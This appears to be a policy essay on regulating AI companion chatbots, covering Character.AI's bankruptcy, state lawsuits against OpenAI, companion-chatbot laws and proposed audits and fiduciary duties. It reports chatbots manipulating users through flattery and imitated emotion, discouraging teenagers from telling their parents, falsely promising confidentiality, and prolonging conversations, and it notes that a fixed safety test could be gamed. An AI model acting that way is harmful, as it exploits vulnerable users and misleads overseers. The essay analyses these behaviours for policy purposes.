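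Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but did not separate the cost of the lawsuits from its other troubles. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs has since bid more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Disney is to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The bankruptcy court will consider both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

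Users' conversations are among the assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose selling them without stronger protection (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). One of their filings describes a test by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me", as recounted in Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

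Character.AI says that the buyer will not get under-18s' accounts or associated data. Adults' chat histories will be transferred so that people can keep using their characters. The company denies that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer, and for users attached to a character, keeping the histories may well be better than deleting them. But Jones raises the problem that if the company trained its models on conversations it had no right to use, leaving out children's accounts doesn't remove the effects of that training from the models being sold. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models.

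### What the states allege

State attorneys general can instead sue under consumer protection laws, which generally require them to prove that a company misled the public. They avoid much of the difficulty the Raines face because they don't have to prove that the company's product caused a particular death.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. These suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Oregon is suing too. As of 25 October, Moen had found no ruling in the Florida case or the October suits he reviewed.

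The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix list the statements and gestures that the states call a façade, including the company's nonprofit origins, an unkept pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. The complaints also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends the same things.

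OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and consults outside experts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) also reports the company's statements that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures count against the idea that most teenagers are hooked, but they don't rule out the allegation about vulnerable teenagers, because an average can hide how those teenagers use it.

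All the incidents in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. That would weaken the case for ordering new safeguards, but not for penalties over earlier claims. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

The threat of being sued for deception could discourage companies from publishing behaviour specifications and safety scores, which outsiders need. OpenAI has published more promises about its assistant than its rivals have, and so has given prosecutors more to compare with its conduct. A company that promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception, even if its product were worse.

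The data claims are simpler. A proposed class action, filed on 13 October for a mother and her two children, concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data, and Montana makes a similar claim under its privacy law. The main federal law on children's data requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows the child's age. OpenAI needs to identify children to protect them, but if its age-prediction software works well, the company can no longer easily say that it didn't know their ages.

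*OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that the eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing. Meta's experience suggests how such cases may end. In August 2026 it agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also accepted stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. A company that has to accept costly safeguards has good reason to want its rivals bound by them too. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI now says it wants "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry".

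### What the rules require

Companies face lawsuits over what they have already done and statutes that govern what they do next. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, and New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, were among the first statutes written for this kind of product. The European Union's AI Act covers AI more broadly. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI, whose terms are in the table.

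| Rule | Does it cover general assistants? | Main duties | Who enforces it | Does it limit design for engagement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 | Probably | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled, keep a protocol for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take a break every three hours | Injured users can sue | No |
| New York, AI companion law | Doubtful | Tell users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and refer suicidal users to help | The attorney general | No |
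| EU, AI Act | Yes | Disclose that it is AI unless this is obvious, and avoid harmful manipulation | National authorities and the European Commission | Only where significant harm is likely |
| China, draft of December 2025 | If they imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally | Remind users after two hours, and have a person take over when someone talks of suicide | The internet regulator and other authorities | Yes, it would forbid making dependence a design goal |

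Whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on how the law defines the term. California's law covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition. Shi and colleagues call the definition reasonably broad but want the law to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unambiguously.

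New York's definition is narrower, covering only systems that ask emotional questions without being prompted. It also exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT, even if people also use it for emotional support. A company could also move further outside the definition by training its assistant to ask fewer questions about feelings, but that might remove some useful ones.

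The American laws would do little for the lonely man even if they covered his assistant. He knows he is talking to software, so he would learn nothing from a reminder. He isn't suicidal, so the crisis protocol doesn't apply. California requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors. Shi and colleagues criticize SB 243 more generally for dealing with single interactions, when the risk they found builds up over weeks.

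An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase use, but the final law left this out. Rules requiring disclosure and crisis referrals are easier to define and check than a rule about how friendly a chatbot may sound, and probably easier to defend under the First Amendment.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm to children. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, so the companies must answer but don't have to change their products. The answers could still lead to enforcement, since the commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices.

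Members of Congress have introduced several bills. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as products under federal law. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Neither was law at the end of 2025. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Europe's ban on manipulation covers all AI systems and carries fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It applies when a manipulative or deceptive technique distorts someone's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pleaded with a suicidal user to stay might violate the ban. The hint that kept people chatting with Jessie worked better than pleading, but it probably wouldn't violate the ban.

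China's draft comes closest to regulating the incentive. It would require companies to let users leave easily, which would rule out most of the tactics in the audit of farewells. It would also forbid companies to aim for dependence, but enforcing that ban would mean proving what a company was aiming for. This would be hard to prove for HH, because OpenAI wanted people to come back more often but says it never wanted them to depend on ChatGPT.

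## What further structures could make the balance accountable?

Most newer proposals focus on things that are easier to check than a company's aims, such as which metrics a team may pursue or who has seen the company's data. Few are law anywhere. Nearly all depend on measuring emotional reliance, which a company can do only by examining private conversations.

### Separating emotional support from growth targets

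Shi and colleagues want regulation to separate emotional support from engagement metrics. In the simplest version, software would flag emotional conversations, and the company would exclude them when counting return visits or comparing versions in A/B tests. The company would pay for this, but the cost to OpenAI would probably be modest because it already runs software that looks for emotional signs.

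The labels would miss a complaint about a colleague made within a request for help with an email. A company could also follow the rule and still profit from reliance, since the lonely man's request for a recipe the next morning would count as a return visit. Leaving users like him out of the figures altogether would prevent this, but it would also give the company less reason to make the assistant useful to them, and it would leave a companion app with almost nothing to count.

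The company would need something else to aim for. Ruan and colleagues propose "flourishing metrics", which combine surveys with records of behaviour and cover areas such as emotional and relational wellbeing. Under their scheme, a gain in one area couldn't hide a serious loss in another. They acknowledge that the measures are still uncalibrated and not ready to serve as a reward signal.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, instead proposes separating staff so that teams accountable for engagement would not control training, evaluation or the thresholds at which the assistant steps in. The company would also record its reasons for each decision that affects users, so a reviewer could later see why the A/B results for HH had outweighed the testers' worries. The separation could easily make little difference in practice, since both teams would answer to the same executives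 and receive the same Code Orange.

In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also target staff pay, citing settlements that made opioid manufacturers stop rewarding staff for selling more opioids. The comparison fits a bonus tied to overnight use, which is close to their own example, but not one tied to total use. Selling more opioids tends to raise the risk of addiction, while an extra visit to ChatGPT may be for help with a spreadsheet.

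### A legal duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who must use their judgement for the benefit of a person who depends on it, as a trustee or a doctor does. Lange argues that developers take on this role when they design an assistant that invites reliance. A general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would qualify. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes loyalty as a ban on benefiting at the other person's expense without their consent. Loyalty doesn't require agreeing with the person, so a loyal assistant could still tell the woman not to send that message to her sister.

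Such a duty could remove the hardest step in the lawsuits, which is proving that a company's decision injured someone. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict makes her judgement unreliable. By the same reasoning, a user would need to show only that the company's interest in engagement had shaped a decision. The evidence would be in training records and launch documents. Lange offers the duty as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, so a legislature would have to make breaching it grounds for a lawsuit.

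He borrows a rule from existing fiduciary practice, under which a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, otherwise keep it from influencing decisions, and stop the activity if it can do neither. But he also explains that financial advice is different, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas a model trained on engagement carries the conflict in its answers. Requiring a company to stop seems reasonable if it trains on retention and can't remove the influence, but would be excessive if it only counts visits.

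The North Carolina General Assembly's bill *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026) shows what a statute might contain. Companies would need "reasonably effective systems" to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and would have to put users' psychological wellbeing ahead of engagement. The duty would cover any company with more than $100,000 in yearly revenue or 5,000 monthly American users. Injured users could claim at least $1,000 per violation, so 100 successful claimants could cost a firm just above the revenue threshold a year's revenue, while the same sum would be negligible for OpenAI.

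The bill's privacy rules would make dependence harder to detect, because it shows up as a pattern in one person's conversations over months. Companies would have to remove whatever links a user to a conversation before storing or analysing it, and chatbots used for mental health support would have to delete messages after 30 days. A company could follow people under pseudonyms, which the bill seems to allow, but then it couldn't identify a user who was becoming dependent in order to help them.

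A company might try to meet this duty by sending a nightly message suggesting that the user call a friend. A company more afraid of lawsuits might end conversations at the first sign of attachment, and this rule, though meant to protect the lonely man, would take away his comfort.

*AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticised an earlier North Carolina duty of loyalty as one of the more sweeping and restrictive state proposals. Lange also discusses the legal scholars Khan and Pozen's objections to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argue that the conflict is part of the business model, that enforcement would be very hard at the platforms' scale, and that calling platforms fiduciaries could displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods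 and proposing it alongside regulation. This largely answers the last objection, but enforcement would still be hard with 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week.

### Audits, and who gets to read them

California has passed a law that will require independent audits of companies that offer companion chatbots, but only if they let children use them. The term "companion chatbots" probably covers some general assistants. The governor signed the law on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

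The state legislature removed much of what would have made those audits useful to outsiders. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) show that earlier drafts would have sent every report to the attorney general, who would have published a yearly account from 2028. Under the final law, the attorney general can request a report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The attorney general therefore needs grounds for suspicion before seeing the document most likely to provide them. After the final vote, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, still announced that auditors' findings would go to the attorney general.

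In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the yearly report to impose major annual costs on the attorney general's office. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 1119*, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. The objection has some force, because the cost of an audit doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. But exempting every small firm would miss companion apps with few, very attached users, so it would be better to scale the audit to the risk.

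The auditor will have to report whether the company has adopted suitable policies and followed them, so a company could pass even if its users grew more reliant on its assistant every month. Shi and colleagues propose auditing outcomes by examining whether heavy emotional use is correlated with rising loneliness or less human contact. This would be closer to the aim, but a correlation wouldn't show whether the use caused these changes.

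Chapman and colleagues propose a better method, the universal holdout. The company would exempt a randomly chosen group of users from its design changes for at least 12 months, then compare them with everyone else. The comparison would also reveal gradual drift that separate A/B tests miss. The company would have to keep an old version running, and it would need permission to give the holdout group urgent safety fixes.

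One paper proposes putting an independent monitor in charge of the audits, with the power to inspect records and interview employees at the company's expense. American courts have used such monitors to reform police departments, though the paper acknowledges that results were uneven. Police reform also has an advantage, because other people often witness a use of force, while emotional reliance on an assistant develops in private and the company holds most of the evidence.

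### Reporting incidents and prevalence

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law drafted for three groups that campaign on consumer rights, privacy and childhood. It would require companies to assess their chatbots for emotional dependence, compulsive use and the most serious outcomes: death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment. Companies would have to publish the results at least every three months, using measures set by the attorney general. The regular figures Steven Adler requested would therefore become mandatory, and OpenAI would no longer choose its own definitions.

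California already has a narrower reporting requirement. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. But more referrals wouldn't necessarily mean that more people in danger got help.

Any published count of cases can make the most careful company look the worst, because that company finds more of them. Chapman and colleagues report that technology companies are already cutting research into harm because plaintiffs use the findings against them. Requiring every company to report the same measurements would reduce the advantage of not looking for harm. A company could still choose detection software that misses borderline cases, so auditors would need to test the software as well as check the totals.

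The model law counts users as dependent if, for example, they call the chatbot their main source of emotional support or are distressed at the thought of losing it. Many of GPT-4o's supporters would meet this definition, but so might isolated people whom the assistant helps. A rise in measured dependence should therefore prompt an investigation before it leads to a penalty. Small firms would also have too few cases to show a trend reliably. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% for heightened attachment, a service with 5,000 weekly users would expect seven or eight cases a week.

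Lange points out that a duty to know about harm also gives the company more power over users, because it must observe them more closely. The model law would restrict "emotional profiling" but exempt analysis for safety. Technical choices can limit who sees users' chats. Nguyen and colleagues ran open models on their own machines, so no chats went to an outside AI company, and the models detected 12 of 14 signs of overreliance satisfactorily in at least one setup. Smaller firms could afford something similar, though the researchers aren't sure how well the models would detect the rarer signs in other users.

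### Tests before launch

Adam's Law will also require a company to assess risks, including severe psychological harm, before it releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot that children can use. The company has to build and pay for the tests, but it can run them on invented conversations, which makes this the least intrusive of the proposals.

A company could call a warmer personality a minor change, or introduce it through several small updates. It could also decide that a teenager who prefers ChatGPT to her friends hasn't suffered *severe* harm. One draft of the law would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors. The legislature dropped that duty but still required companies to assess the risks and describe what they have done about them.

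A required pass mark would be stronger, but a company could train its model to do well on a fixed test. To make this harder, regulators could keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly. The test should also include people whom a good assistant ought to comfort. Otherwise, an assistant could get an excellent score by turning away everyone who is upset.

### Access for researchers

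Chapman and colleagues want courts to make companies help independent researchers through donated conversations and, in some cases, direct access to private data. Companies would also pay into a fund they didn't control, and couldn't sue researchers who respected privacy rules. But a company might comply by releasing a sample of single conversations with the dates removed, which wouldn't let researchers track how users change over time.

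Giving researchers full access to conversations would expose users, because a detailed story about a marriage can identify someone even after names are removed. Users could instead choose to donate their chats. In the survey for Nguyen and colleagues' study, 167 of 303 Character.AI and Replika users agreed to do so, but 37 of those supplied only screenshots of fragments. The model law would help by giving everyone the right to download their conversations in a usable format. Donors would still differ from people who refuse, so researchers would also need the company's totals. Small firms could meet a download rule fairly cheaply, but they might be unable to provide a secure system for visiting researchers.

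### What a court could order

*Designing Technology Remedies* comes from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the University of Southern California's Neely Center and Tech Justice Law. Tech Justice Law represents families suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in strong remedies, but the paper reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies and criticises some popular ones. It leaves out remedies that rely mainly on users' consent, because people stop reading the requests. It also leaves out staff training, which hasn't been shown to improve design.

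The authors want courts to ban the specific features that caused the harm in a case. They suggest banning replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, which would cover the companion that hints at one more thing to say. Flattery is harder to ban because if a court told OpenAI to stop training on thumbs-up ratings, the company could comply and then choose among versions by how often users return, which would favor flattery in much the same way.

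Free speech law also limits such orders. EPIC, the privacy group that helped draft the model law, advised Maryland in *Testimony H.B. 952 (Chatbots)* (2026) that a state is probably safest regulating demonstrably harmful replies that a company wouldn't claim as its own speech. Replies that encourage suicide are an example, but replies that side with the woman against her sister probably aren't.

A court order binds only the companies in the case and may come years after the harm, but it can create a lasting public record. The 1998 tobacco settlements made manufacturers publish internal documents, which researchers and journalists still use. A similar archive for chatbots would need to leave out users' conversations. The goal would also have to differ, because the tobacco settlements aimed to reduce smoking and no sensible court would want to reduce helpful conversations.

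### An update that raises daily use by 3%

Suppose a company with 1.2 billion weekly users develops a slightly warmer version of its assistant. Daily use rises by 3%, and the share of weekly users who show signs of emotional reliance rises by 10%, from 0.15% to 0.165%. If the company released the update to everyone, another 180,000 people a week would show such signs, though the number harmed could be much smaller.

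The company is likely to notice the growth first. If people use the assistant on three days a week, an A/B test needs about 23,000 users in each group to detect a 3% rise in the share who open it on a given day. For the signs of reliance, the formula used earlier gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.00165 × 0.99835] ÷ 0.00015² ≈ 1.1 million

A test with 100,000 users in each group would therefore probably detect the growth but not the reliance. Running the larger test would lead about 165 more people to show signs of reliance. A firm with only 100,000 users could not run that test and would have to depend on invented conversations.

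Suppose most of the proposals are in force, so the company must run the larger test, publish figures every quarter, keep a holdout group and give an auditor its usage data. The auditor's report goes automatically to the attorney general. The company tests the update in January and launches it on 1 February.

| Who | What they learn | When | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product team | Daily use rose by 3% | January | Recommend the launch |
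| Safety staff | Signs of reliance rose by 10% | January | Object, or stop the launch if the company lets them |
| The public | More users showed signs of reliance that quarter | Late April | Ask questions, complain or leave |
| Auditor | Both test results and the recorded reasons for launching | By December | Report the decision |
| Attorney general | The auditor's full findings | By the following March | Investigate, sue or ask a court to order changes |
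| Outside researchers | How the holdout group fared over a year | After the following February | Publish |

The public would see only the first-quarter average, about 0.16%, which would understate the rise because it includes January, before the launch. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the update or a bad winter had caused the rise. The company could make the reported rise even smaller by counting signs of reliance per visit. If signs rose 10% and visits rose 3%, signs per visit would rise only 6.8% (1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.068).

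Under Adam's Law alone, most of the table would be empty. If the extra reliance were among adults, the law would not give outsiders access to the figures. If it were among teenagers, the company would have to assess the risk, provided the update counted as a substantial modification. An auditor would later check the company's compliance, and the attorney general could read the report only with cause.

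Even with every proposal described here in force, only people inside the company could prevent the harm in January, because none of the proposals lets an outsider hold an ordinary update. A further rule could require the company to set in advance how large a rise in reliance would pause a launch, and to send both test results to an outside monitor with the power to hold the update for, say, 30 days. The rule would also delay useful improvements, so the threshold should be high enough that chance alone doesn't often trigger it.

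The monitor could spend the month finding out what made up the 10%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on signs that recur and combine rather than isolated remarks. If most of the rise came from people telling the assistant once that they would miss it, the company could launch and keep watching. If it came from people who were losing sleep and had stopped seeing friends, the company should keep the old tone and release the other improvements. If nobody could act until the attorney general received the audit, the lonely man would have more than a year to grow attached to the new version, and withdrawing it would hurt him too.
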